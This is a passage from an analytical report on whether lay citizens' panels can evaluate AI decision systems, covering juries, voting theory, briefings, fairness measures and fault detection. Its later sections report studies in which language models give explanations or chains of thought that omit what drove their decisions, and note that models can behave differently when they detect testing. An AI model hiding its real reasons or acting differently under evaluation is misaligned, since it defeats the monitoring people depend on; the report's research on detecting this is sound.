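- System B combined many decision trees. It was as accurate as a human expert, and it could show which factors mattered but not how they mattered.
- System C used deep learning. It was more accurate than a human expert and gave no explanation.

The jurors voted anonymously after hearing witnesses and discussing the systems in small groups. The last column of this table shows how many thought it was very or fairly important for a person to receive an explanation.

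| Scenario | System A | System B | System C | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the healthcare scenarios, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. Some pointed out that stroke patients rarely ask how their doctor reached the diagnosis. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner needs to know that they have won but not the order in which the balls came up. The jurors still wanted a doctor to deliver the news and answer questions. They also worried that doctors might lose their skills or follow the system when it was wrong, and asked who would be responsible for a fatal mistake.

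Accuracy mattered less to the jurors in recruitment, because they doubted that any job had a single best candidate. They thought an explanation would help rejected applicants do better next time. The jurors debated the criminal justice scenario most passionately. Those who wanted explanations thought these could help offenders change and give them something to discuss with the police. Others put more weight on identifying who would reoffend, or hoped that a system would be less biased than individual officers. System A, which gave a full explanation, received the most votes, but 21 of the 36 jurors preferred a system that gave only a partial explanation or none.

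Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that citizens may not want a right to an explanation in all circumstances, and recommend different rules for different fields. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, used the findings in their guidance on explaining AI decisions.

*Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* (McGrath, 2021) questions whether the jurors' preferences were so clear. It reanalyses the juries using the concept of ambivalence, adds further measures, and argues that allowing for other forms of explanation might have changed the findings. The votes give this some support. In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors thought an explanation was at least fairly important, but only three voted for a system that offered one. At least ten jurors therefore valued an explanation but gave it up for the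 sake of accuracy.

A hospital may not have to choose between accuracy and explanations. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are sometimes about as accurate as complex ones, and suggest that developers could show the results of both. They chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to match the performance of real systems. A vote for System C therefore shows that jurors would give up explanations for the stated gain in accuracy, but not that the product a hospital buys would offer that gain.

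The contrast between healthcare and the other fields is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the witnesses were different. The healthcare witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. In the other two scenarios, jurors heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be judged by them. A rejected job applicant might have persuaded more jurors to insist on an explanation, and someone held in custody because of a wrong prediction might have persuaded them that accuracy mattered more.

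### What panels produce when they write their own conclusions

The Brussels jury on rationing electricity had to come up with its own options, whereas the British jurors chose between options that the organisers had prepared. A computer scientist and a legal scholar briefed the Brussels members, and the organisers left at least two weeks between sessions to give them time to think. Rogliano and Pop Stefanija explain that members thought first about their own homes, then about their neighbours and relatives, and then imagined themselves in other people's situations.

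Besides its seven principles, the jury listed 29 households and chose five as priorities, along with the five most important of 30 values. Pop Stefanija was struck that the members arrived at a principle of solidarity, under which people who need less electricity give some to those who need it most. The list of five priority households is closer to a usable rule than "fairness" is, because an engineer could program the system to serve those households first. But the list doesn't specify how much power everyone else should lose. The system could keep one household at full power while ten others go dark, or it could give all eleven less. The jury would have to quantify that trade-off before anyone could check whether the system followed it.

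Larger panels with broader questions have mostly asked for institutions and safeguards. In November 2025, 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland met for four days and made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, public awareness-raising and labels for work made by humans. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the participants did not want AI to decide for them and called for limits on its autonomy. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered for the assembly. The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the right. The final draw corrected for education, but only partly for politics.

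In 2023, an Australian jury considered a more specific question, about when health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Thirty people spent 15 days online and three in Sydney, though two missed the final meetings because of illness. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) report in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* that the jurors studied four cases, learned about cognitive biases and questioned experts. The jurors identified several risks, including narrow training data, false positives that lead to unnecessary recalls, and doctors who trust the system too readily. Fifteen recommendations received the required support of at least 24 jurors, and the first was for an independently governed charter for AI in healthcare. Carter and colleagues note that many recommendations were more general than the question, although all the evidence was about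 screening and diagnosis.

Panels do reject some of their own ideas. In Snohomish County, Washington State, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

These recommendations could help a government write rules for AI. They would be less useful for deciding whether a particular diagnostic system was safe to switch on, because a person can know that narrow training data is dangerous and still fail to recognise it in a real dataset.

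### Why a group might judge better than its members

The best-known reason to trust a group's verdict is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each person has the same probability, p, of being right. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than any one member, and adding people lowers its probability further.

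A panel of 25 reaches the correct verdict if at least 13 members vote for it. The probability of this is the sum of C(25, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(25 − k) for every k from 13 to 25, where p is the probability that each member is right and C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 25. Majority voting raises accuracy to about 85% if each member is right 60% of the time, but lowers it to about 15% if each is right 40% of the time.

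#### Independence

Members of a real panel read the same briefing and talk to one another, so their votes are not independent. Suppose the 25 members form five groups of five, and each group always votes together. The panel then has only five independent opinions. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 68% of the time.

A shared briefing can do similar damage even if the members never speak to each other. Suppose the briefing is sound in 80% of cases, when each member is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, when each is right only 20% of the time. Each member is still right 60% of the time on average, and the majority is now right in about 79% of cases. Adding members could not raise this above 80%, because most members are wrong when the briefing is misleading.

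The British juries may show some of this influence. They heard the same evidence and voted similarly in three of the four scenarios. On recruitment, however, the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B. If all 36 jurors had voted independently and both juries had been equally inclined towards System B, a gap this wide would occur only about 2% of the time. One such result in four scenarios could still be luck, but it would also be expected if the jurors in each room had persuaded one another.

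Discussion may make up for this by letting members correct one another's mistakes. Suppose it raises each member's chance of being right from 60% to 70%, but also leaves the panel with the five blocs of the earlier example. The majority is then right about 84% of the time, almost the same as for 25 independent people who are each right 60% of the time. Deliberation improves the verdict only if members gain more accuracy by learning from one another than the panel loses through copying.

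#### Competence above chance

Members of a citizens' jury won't necessarily be right more than half the time. The same people might be good at judging whether a rejection letter makes sense but bad at judging whether a difference in false positive rates proves bias. Hidden faults are especially difficult to judge. If a faulty system looks fine to most people, each member's chance of judging it correctly is well below one half, and a majority vote will almost certainly approve it.

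Discussion can help in a way that the theorem leaves out. If each of 18 jurors independently has a 10% chance of noticing a particular fault, the chance that at least one notices it is about 85%. A panel could then find a fault that most members would have missed on their own, provided that the person who notices it speaks up and the others recognise that it matters.

One juror in Coventry did spot a possible fault in the kidney system, writing that its data would favour people who were already relatively well. Van der Veer and colleagues explain that this is a real concern because only patients who are well enough for a transplant receive a kidney, which leaves little data on sicker patients who might also benefit. The system could be very accurate for the patients in its records and still underestimate the others. But the juror raised this in the written reasons that accompanied the votes,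 so the other jurors may not have heard it before they voted. Across both juries, 33 of the 36 jurors chose System C, which would have made such a bias the hardest to find. They may have thought its accuracy was worth the risk, but the votes do not show whether they considered the risk.

#### A right answer to find

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Two such questions are whether a welfare system recorded the wrong person's income and whether it flags single parents more often than other applicants. But nobody can look up how many wrongful investigations are worth accepting to catch one more error. Even if moral questions do have correct answers, as some philosophers think, a researcher would already have to know them to measure how often a panel finds them.

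The vote of 33 to 3 for System C is therefore evidence of what a varied group of people wanted after five days of learning and discussion. It does not mean that System C was 92% likely to be the right choice. For a decision about values, evidence of what people want may be what a government needs, and a larger panel helps because it represents the public more precisely, not because it is more likely to be correct.

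### Judging policies and finding faults

Most of these exercises asked people about policies or imaginary systems. The Colorado participants discussed a law, and the Swiss, Australian and Snohomish panels recommended how institutions should use AI. The electricity shortage in Brussels was hypothetical, as were the three systems in the British juries. Arnesen and colleagues came closer to practice by asking about concrete uses of AI in public services, but they measured support for those uses, not whether participants could tell a good system from a bad one.

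As a result, this research can't be used to estimate p, and without an estimate the theorem gives no reason to trust a panel's verdict on a real system. Researchers could estimate p by giving panels a set of systems, some with known faults. They would have to count false positives as well as false negatives, since a panel that objected to every system would catch every fault but be useless. They would also need to record each member's verdict before the discussion, to see whether deliberation improved it. The British juries already had two parallel groups, identical materials and anonymous votes. To run this kind of test, their organisers would have needed to add a vote before the discussion and at least one system with a known fault.

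## What information does a lay panel need, and can its members use it?

Whether a lay panel notices a fault in an AI system depends partly on what information its members have and whether they understand it. If a city never counts wrongful investigations, a jury cannot object that there were 800 of them. The count is also of little use to jurors who misread it.

### What to put in front of a panel

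Suppose the city in the welfare example asks a citizens' jury whether to keep the low threshold, which sends 1,000 of 10,000 applicants for investigation. The jury would need at least the following:

| Information | Why the jury needs it |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the system | A city that wants to recover money may accept different mistakes from one that wants to correct errors before applicants fall into debt. |
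| The alternatives, including the present human process | If caseworkers now find the same 200 errors with 900 wrongful investigations, the system is an improvement. If they need only 500, it is a step backwards. |
| Counts of each kind of error, by group | The 800 wrongful investigations may fall mostly on one group. |
| The severity of each error | A missed overpayment of €20 and one of €20,000 both count as one false negative. |
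| The threshold and who set it | Jurors may assume that the data determined the number of investigations, when an official chose it to fit a budget. |
| Sample cases | A file can reveal faults that totals hide, such as income that belongs to somebody else. |
| Routes of appeal | A mistake that an applicant can reverse in a week does less harm than one that takes a year. |
| What nobody knows | Some of the other figures may be guesses. |

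An overall error rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 2,000 of the applicants are single parents, and 3% of applications in every group contain serious errors. Then about 1,940 single parents and 7,760 other people have sent in sound applications. If each of these two groups receives 400 of the 800 wrongful investigations, the city wrongly investigates about 21% of those single parents and 5% of the others, although the overall rate is still 8%.

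The city should draw the sample cases at random, because an official who picked ten memorable files might well choose ten frauds. In a random sample of ten from the 1,000 files that the system flags, about eight would belong to people with sound applications.

The welfare example supplies every number, which makes it easy to overlook what a real city wouldn't know. A city that investigates only the applicants its system flags will learn about the 200 errors and the 800 wrongful investigations, but not about the 100 errors the system missed. To estimate those, it has to investigate some unflagged applicants. If it checked 500 of the 9,000 at random and found six errors, its best estimate would be 108 missed errors, but the true number could plausibly be from about 40 to 230. A briefing that gives only the 108 makes the system's performance seem much more certain than it is.

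Jurors may not ask for all this. *Democratising decisions about technology* (2019) describes a citizens' jury held in 2018 by the RSA, a British charity. Between 25 and 29 people from England and Wales met for four days to consider when it is appropriate to use automated decision systems, and recommended 16 questions for other people to ask about them. None of the 16 questions is about what officials did before, how many mistakes of each kind the system makes, or where the threshold lies, though one juror did wonder whether a desk sergeant would reach the same decision as the machine. Organisers should therefore supply this information without waiting for a request. The jurors also suggested asking who profits from the system, a question that is missing from the table above and probably belongs there.

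Few applicants would read a document that answered all the jurors' questions. A public body could publish a short notice for everyone and a fuller record for anyone who wants to check. People need to know that a system is in use and how to challenge it, so this belongs in the notice. The record can include how the developers trained the system and whether they had enough data.

This arrangement works only if somebody reads the record, which a panel could do. It also lets the public body leave embarrassing figures in the record, where few people will see them. A notice saying that the city "uses software to help select applications for review" would be true but would worry almost nobody. The city could add in one more sentence that eight in ten of the people selected have sound applications.

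### Percentages and counts

An engineer would probably describe the low threshold with three percentages. The base rate (the share of applications that are faulty) is 3%, the sensitivity (the share of faulty applications that the system flags) is 67%, and the false positive rate (the share of sound applications that it flags) is 8%. At these rates, 80% of the investigations are mistaken, but a reader could easily conclude that only 8% are.

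Of the 10,000 applicants, 300 submitted faulty applications and 9,700 submitted sound ones. The system flags 200 of the faulty applications and 800 of the sound ones. The three percentages can therefore be restated in one sentence: of the 1,000 people investigated, 800 had done nothing wrong.

Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. They work because they follow one population from start to finish and so already include the base rate. Whole numbers are not enough if they describe two groups of equal size, as when a briefing says that the system flags 67 of every 100 faulty applications and 8 of every 100 sound ones. Readers still have to account for sound applications being far more common.

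In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this type, each in two versions a week apart. None of the students knew Bayes' theorem, the formula for such calculations. An answer counted as correct only if it was exact, apart from rounding, and the written working showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% with counts. When the problems supplied the totals needed for the last step, the figures were 28% and 50%.

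Many of the wrong answers followed a pattern. At the welfare office, where 20% of investigations find an error, the most common mistake would be to multiply the base rate by the sensitivity and answer 2%. Another would be to repeat the sensitivity, 67%, and a third would be to subtract the false positive rate from the sensitivity and answer 59%. Jurors who read the same page but made different mistakes could therefore disagree about whether investigations usually find an error or hardly ever do.

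Later research supports the advantage of counts but is less encouraging about how many people succeed. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, analysed 90 effects from 30 papers. In this meta-analysis, an average of 4% of people solved the problems when given percentages and 24% when given counts, according to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*.

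Weber and colleagues found that many participants turned the counts back into probabilities before they started calculating, and so lost the advantage of counts. They suspect that school mathematics had taught people to trust probabilities more. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* suggests that people need a certain level of numeracy before counts help them. According to a review, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026), 20% to 50% of people typically succeed with counts, and training and pictures also help.

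Professionals have the same difficulty. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* cites a study in which only 21% of 160 gynaecologists correctly worked out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. After they learned to convert percentages into counts, 87% could do it. Doctors are used to studying for tests, so a jury might improve less, but an hour of practice would probably help more than a better-written page. The experts who advise the jury might also benefit from that hour.

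The 24% probably understates how many jurors could use a good briefing. These experiments asked people to calculate an answer that a briefing can give them, as in "of 1,000 people investigated, 800 had done nothing wrong". But jurors who cannot do the calculation have to trust whoever did, and writers of briefings make mistakes too. The RSA's report says that a facial recognition system in South Wales "mistakenly identified innocent people as suspects 91 percent of the time". A reader could easily think that the cameras had flagged nine out of ten innocent passers-by, but the figure means that 91% of the system's matches were wrong. For London's Notting Hill Carnival, the report gives the counts, 99 wrong matches out of 102, which are much harder to misread.

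### Do people understand measures of fairness?

Comparing groups is harder still, because there are several measures of fairness and they can conflict. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether people understood three of them. In the welfare office, these would mean:

- *Demographic parity*: the city investigates the same share of single parents as of other applicants, regardless of how many in each group have made errors.
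- *Equal opportunity*: one type of error is equally common in both groups. The researchers tested one version for false negatives and another for false positives.
- *Equalised odds*: both types of error are equally common in both groups.

In the first study, 147 people read about demographic parity as a rule for hiring, giving employee awards or judging a student art project, and answered nine questions about it. One question about hiring was whether the rule would always let a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants, which it would not. The average score was 6.2, but seven of the questions had only two possible answers, and someone who guessed would get 3.5 of those right on average. Some mistakes may reflect disagreement with the rule, since people who said they had applied only the rule scored 7.1 on average, while those who said they had mixed in their own ideas scored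 4.7.

In the second study, 349 people each read one of four versions of the rule, with pictures. People with more education understood the rule better, and the version based on false negatives was significantly harder to understand than the others. People with low comprehension scores tended to express less negative views of the rule they had read.

That last result seriously weakens a panel's approval as evidence. If people object less to a rule they have misunderstood, a vote in favour may mean either that the rule is acceptable or that the explanation failed. Asking members how confident they feel is not a reliable way to tell which. In the first study, the correlation between confidence and score was 0.39, so confidence explained only about 15% of the variation in how people ranked. A short test of understanding before the vote would be more informative.

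*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), which tested a fairness tool for people without technical training, also found that they do not always understand the measures they must choose between. It recommends building short comprehension checks into such tools and treating the results of a single session as preliminary. It adds that researchers who combine people's preferences into a policy should give more weight to people who understand the measures better.

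This last recommendation would be a mistake for a jury. Education predicts comprehension, so following it would shift influence away from people with less schooling, whom Saha and colleagues expect these systems to affect more. Organisers could instead use the checks to find which explanations failed, explain those points again, and give everyone an equal vote.

Researchers can also avoid explaining the measures. *EARN Fairness* (2024) describes studies in which people divided up loan money or labelled a system's decisions as fair or unfair, and the researchers then worked out which measure best matched their answers. This is easier for participants, but they cannot check whether the researchers chose the right measure.

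*I think this is fair* (2025) points out that studies asking people to name their favourite measure overlook how they judge fairness for particular personal features, such as age or gender. For the welfare office, this suggests asking the jury which groups to compare before asking how to compare them. If the city never separates single parents from other applicants, none of the three measures will show that it treats them differently.

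### Who controls the briefing?

Two accurate briefings on the low threshold could push a jury in opposite directions. In one, jurors might learn that four out of five investigations are of people who had done nothing wrong. In the other, they might learn that the system finds two thirds of all serious errors and that 92% of people with sound applications are not investigated. The phrase "had done nothing wrong" is itself slightly loaded, since it implies that the other 200 people investigated had done something wrong, when some of them may have made honest mistakes.

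An omitted option is harder to detect than a slanted sentence. If the city asks its jury to choose between the low threshold and the high one, jurors may never consider phoning applicants before opening an investigation, choosing cases at random, or doing without the model. The British juries on explanation faced a similar restriction, because none of their three imaginary systems was both highly accurate and easy to explain.

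The RSA's jury is a useful example because the RSA disclosed who controlled each part of the process. Google's AI company, DeepMind, commissioned and funded the jury but, according to the RSA, had no part in designing or running it. The RSA chose the 24 expert witnesses with help from an advisory group that it had also chosen. Between sessions, RSA staff summarised the discussions, and the jurors approved or corrected the summaries when they next met. The final report is based on those summaries.

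All of this gave the RSA a great deal of influence, though there is no evidence that it distorted the result. The jury was asked under what conditions, "if any", it is appropriate to use these systems. Jurors could have answered "none", but the wording invites a list of conditions, which is what they produced. The RSA acknowledges that organisers often frame a jury's question from the top down, and suggests that future jurors could keep their own records.

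The usual safeguard is an independent advisory group, whose members check draft materials for bias and help choose the witnesses. The British juries on explanation had three outside reviewers, and the RSA's group had nine members from universities, companies, a government innovation agency and non-profit organisations. None of the listed affiliations was with an organisation of people judged by automated systems. The RSA did hold two separate workshops with young men from ethnic minorities, because it thought a roughly representative jury might drown out their experiences.

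The advisers need to differ in how they would answer the jury's question, as well as being independent. For the welfare office, a balanced group might include a fraud investigator, a welfare rights adviser, a statistician and someone the city had wrongly investigated. Each could have the right to add one witness or option, and to publish any objection the organisers rejected. The welfare rights adviser, for example, would probably ask why the options did not include a phone call.

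Jurors should also be able to call their own witnesses. They can do this better after hearing the first ones, so they need a gap between sessions. The RSA's first two sessions were about three weeks apart, which would have been long enough.

None of these safeguards measures how much the briefing affects the verdict. Organisers could measure this by commissioning two equally accurate briefings from people on opposite sides and giving each to several juries. If the verdicts tended to match the side that wrote the briefing, they would be poor evidence about the system. Comparing the British juries could not have revealed this effect, because both heard the same presentations.

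### AI tools that select and summarise

Researchers have built AI tools to choose what participants read and to summarise what they think, two of the tasks that make briefings influential. The best-known is the Habermas Machine (Tessler et al., 2024), which uses a language model to turn a group's written opinions into a statement that its members might all accept. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) accept in *Rules Before Oracles* that the tool could find more common ground than a human mediator, but they object to using an AI mediator for binding decisions.

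They object that nobody can reconstruct how the model reached its statement. They compare it to a vote count that is demonstrably accurate but impossible to audit, which most people would reject. The comparison is persuasive for a secret summary that goes straight to a minister. It is weaker when members can read the draft beside their own opinions and reject it, since they can judge a statement without knowing how the model produced it. Even then, they may not notice that the draft leaves out an argument only one person made.

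Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, doubts that language models can combine different perspectives reliably. His evidence comes from 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. He measures the quality of their reasoning with the Deliberative Reason Index, for which participants rate statements about an issue and rank several policies. For each pair of participants, the index measures the gap between the correlation of their ratings and the correlation of their policy rankings. If the correlations are 0.6 and 0.2, the gap is 0.4. The group's score is 1 minus twice the average gap, so an average gap of 0.4 gives a score of 0.2. A group can score highly without agreeing, as long as its members differ about the policies to the same extent that they differ about the statements.

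The AI groups were about as respectful as human ones and justified their positions about as well. But their scores on the index improved only slightly, mostly on less ethically contested topics. They also began with about a third as much diversity of views as human assemblies. The AI agents moved further apart during deliberation, whereas human participants usually move closer together.

These results are strong evidence against replacing a jury with AI agents. They are weaker evidence against the Habermas Machine, because its diversity of opinion comes from real people, not from the model. Flechtner accepts that language models can support human reasoning as long as people keep the final authority.

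Giving people access to the original evidence can make such tools easier to check. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had an AI interviewer ask people about their working lives and their views on policies such as a higher minimum wage. A language model then predicted how much each person would support a proposal and placed them on a chart. Participants could open other people's profiles, read extracts from the interviews, hear the recordings, and dispute their own position if they thought it was wrong.

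In a randomised experiment with 181 people, those who used the chart considered the process more legitimate and understood other people's views better, even though everyone encountered decisions they had opposed. For a lay panel, the recordings and the option to disagree are probably more valuable than the rise in perceived legitimacy. People might feel better about a bad decision after hearing sympathetic voices, and the experiment did not test whether the decisions were good.

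Syed and colleagues want participants in online polls to be able to check why they were shown an argument. The polls they have in mind receive too many submissions for anyone to read them all, so a published rule would choose which arguments each person sees. The rule would use only records of who endorsed which argument and which arguments people had marked as supporting or rebutting others. Anyone could repeat the calculation, and a person who suspected bias could point to a wrong record or criticise the rule itself. Participants could also change how much weight the rule gave to each type of link.

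They tested the rule in about 17,000 simulated runs. The arguments it selected covered a share of the available reasons only 3.5 percentage points below the upper limit for any method, so a secret algorithm could have done little better. A random selection covered just as many reasons when every submission gave genuine ones, but the rule did better when some submissions gave none. A group that flooded the debate with similar arguments reduced coverage from 81% to 34%, or to 44% with a version of the rule that adjusted for the number of authors. All the participants were simulated, so the study could not show whether real people would check the calculation.

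A jury of 25 can hear every member speak, so it hardly needs an algorithm to choose between their arguments. Its organisers still choose the witnesses and documents, and they could publish their reasons for each choice and a list of what they considered but left out. If they use AI to summarise the evidence, they could link every sentence of the summary to its source passage. The jurors could then divide the links among themselves and check them before the vote.

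## Which faults will a lay panel miss?

A lay panel with a complete and honest briefing can still approve a faulty system. The fault may be too rare to turn up in the cases the panel reads, or too slight to show in any single decision. The system may also give misleading reasons for its decisions, or persuade the panel with arguments that sound better than they are. Experts miss many of the same faults if they also read decisions one at a time.

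### Rare faults

Suppose 100 people each read 50 different decisions, chosen at random, and find no fault in any of the 5,000. If the system makes a faulty decision with probability p, the chance of drawing 5,000 sound ones is (1 − p)^5000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.06%. The general version is known as the rule of three: after n randomly chosen cases with no fault, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 3/n. (The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.)

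The panel can therefore rule out fault rates above about 6 in 10,000, but not lower ones. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 cases without a fault. Each member would have to read 3,000 of them, which would take 250 hours at five minutes a case. If the fault occurred in one decision per 100,000, the original 5,000 cases would have only about a 5% chance of including even one example. A system making a million decisions would still harm about ten people a year, which may be tolerable if the harm is a late letter but not if it is a death.

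These figures assume that readers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, the upper bound for 5,000 cases doubles to 0.12%. Giving each file to two readers doesn't help, because it halves the number of files the panel covers but raises the share of faults caught only from 50% to 75%, assuming the readers work independently. It would be more useful to include some files with known faults and count how many the readers find.

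Experts who read random files are also likely to miss a rare fault, but they can search for faults directly. An engineer could pull out every application from someone with two employers, or write a thousand artificial ones. Lay members may know where to look, especially if they have had an unusual payslip themselves. A fault that affects one application in 100,000 might affect half of those with a particular kind of payslip, and reading ten such files would almost certainly reveal it. But a targeted search doesn't measure the fault rate in the rest of the files, so it can't replace the random sample.

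### Bias that no single file reveals

Other faults affect many decisions but can't be seen in any single one. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Over 2,500 applications, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, the model treated the same debts as an insurmountable problem in one application and a minor one in the other. Someone who read only one of those decisions would probably have found it reasonable.

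A panel that reads real files has no second version of each file to compare. With 50 files from each religious group, a gap of 3.7 percentage points is about two extra approvals, and chance alone would often produce a gap of five approvals in either direction. If the system approved about half of all applicants, a reviewer would need roughly 2,900 files from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the gap would not prove that religion affected the decisions, because the groups might also differ in income or debt, a problem the altered pairs avoid.

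Reviewers may also look for bias in the wrong direction. When the same researchers tested decisions about which job applicants to interview, several models favoured women and people with names associated with Black Americans, mostly by three to five points. One model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish. A language model, rather than the researchers, proposed features that might matter after reading 30 applications. Software then tested each feature on progressively larger samples, correcting for the number of features.

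Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. A panel could judge whether an employer has a good reason to prefer Spanish speakers, but neither a panel nor an ethicist would discover that the system has this preference by reading 50 files. A statistician who could run altered applications through the system might find it in an afternoon, so access matters as much as training. All seven models in the study date from 2025, and newer models may have different biases.

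### Reasons that leave out the cause

The models also gave reasons for their decisions. In the religion experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the altered sentence had changed the outcome, so most of its explanations in those cases were unfaithful, meaning they did not state what drove the decision.

Many recent models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how often this text discloses what influenced the answer in 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Young added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. The average was 53.9% for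 hints that relied on the user's opinion.

A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of them and only in the answer in 0.5%. These searches probably overstate how often the reasoning discloses the hint's influence, since it can mention a hint without saying that the hint had any effect.

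A decision letter to a welfare applicant is more like the final answer than the chain of thought, so a panel reviewing a welfare system should ask for both the letters and the chains of thought, if the city keeps both. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete. This seems right, but a chain of thought is better for finding faults than for ruling them out. The panel has good evidence of a fault if the reasoning includes a statement that an applicant's religion counted against her, but it learns very little if religion is never mentioned.

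Young's questions came from academic tests, so the percentages may not carry over to moral choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded models' answers to moral dilemmas on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which puts reasoning from general ethical principles at the top. Nearly all the models gave justifications at the highest stages, but some paired them with actions that belonged to a lower stage. A panel that judged only the justifications could not have identified those models.

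Expert readers would have the same difficulty, because the cause is not in the text. They can find it only by changing the input and seeing whether the decision changes. Models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so reviewers should also review decisions from ordinary use.

### Good answers reached by a bad route

A panel might try to avoid the problem of explanations by checking only whether it agrees with the decisions. Haas and colleagues, who include researchers from Google DeepMind, argue in a 2026 *Nature* paper that this is not enough (UAB Reporter, 2026). They distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations).

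A system that ranks patients for kidney transplants by how close they live to the hospital might rank ten sample patients exactly as a lay panel would, if the sicker patients happened to live closer. The panel would then approve the system. The panel could expose the mistake by changing the patients' addresses, keeping their medical records the same, and seeing whether the ranking changes.

Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on variations of the same case. Some changes should alter the verdict, such as adding that a lie to one's spouse was part of a surprise party, while others should not, such as moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday. They also want testers to write new dilemmas, since models have probably been trained on the famous ones and the commentary on them. Testers should vary the question format too. In one study they cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions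 depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short answer.

Some evidence suggests that models agree with people's verdicts more than with their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven models and a pool of five human annotators answered 500 short moral questions. The three strongest models matched the human majority in 88% to 89% of cases. When people and models judged an everyday action wrong, they also selected the principles at stake, such as harm or promise-keeping. The overlap between two selections (the number of principles in both divided by the number in either) averaged 0.35 between a person and a model, compared with 0.69 between two of the strongest models.

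But the overlap between two people was only 0.42, so most of the gap between people and models may be ordinary disagreement about how to label a reason. Five annotators are also too few to represent the public. The overlap of 0.69 between models is more worrying. If models from different companies give such similar reasons, a city that asks a second model to check the first will get less independent advice than it expects.

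Tidy examples may also make a system look better than it is. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, and recognise when they needed more information. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models did better than lay people on standard examples, but several did worse when the relevant facts were buried in detail. The results in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) are more encouraging. Adding morally irrelevant noise to cases changed how many features eight models listed but had little effect on the moral content.

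The disagreement gives a panel good reason to test a system on complete files instead of one-paragraph summaries. Philosophers would need the same files because they, like everyone else, cannot tell from a list of correct verdicts how the system reached those verdicts.

### Persuasive advisers

People tend to like AI moral advice when they read it. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

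Scientific American quotes the researchers' claim that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". May objects that calling this moral expertise presumes a capacity nobody can yet test for. The ratings measure how the advice struck its readers, which may depend a good deal on the prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this criticism of an earlier experiment by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. In that experiment, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred GPT-4's evaluations to the human ones, which were by undergraduates who may simply have written less well.

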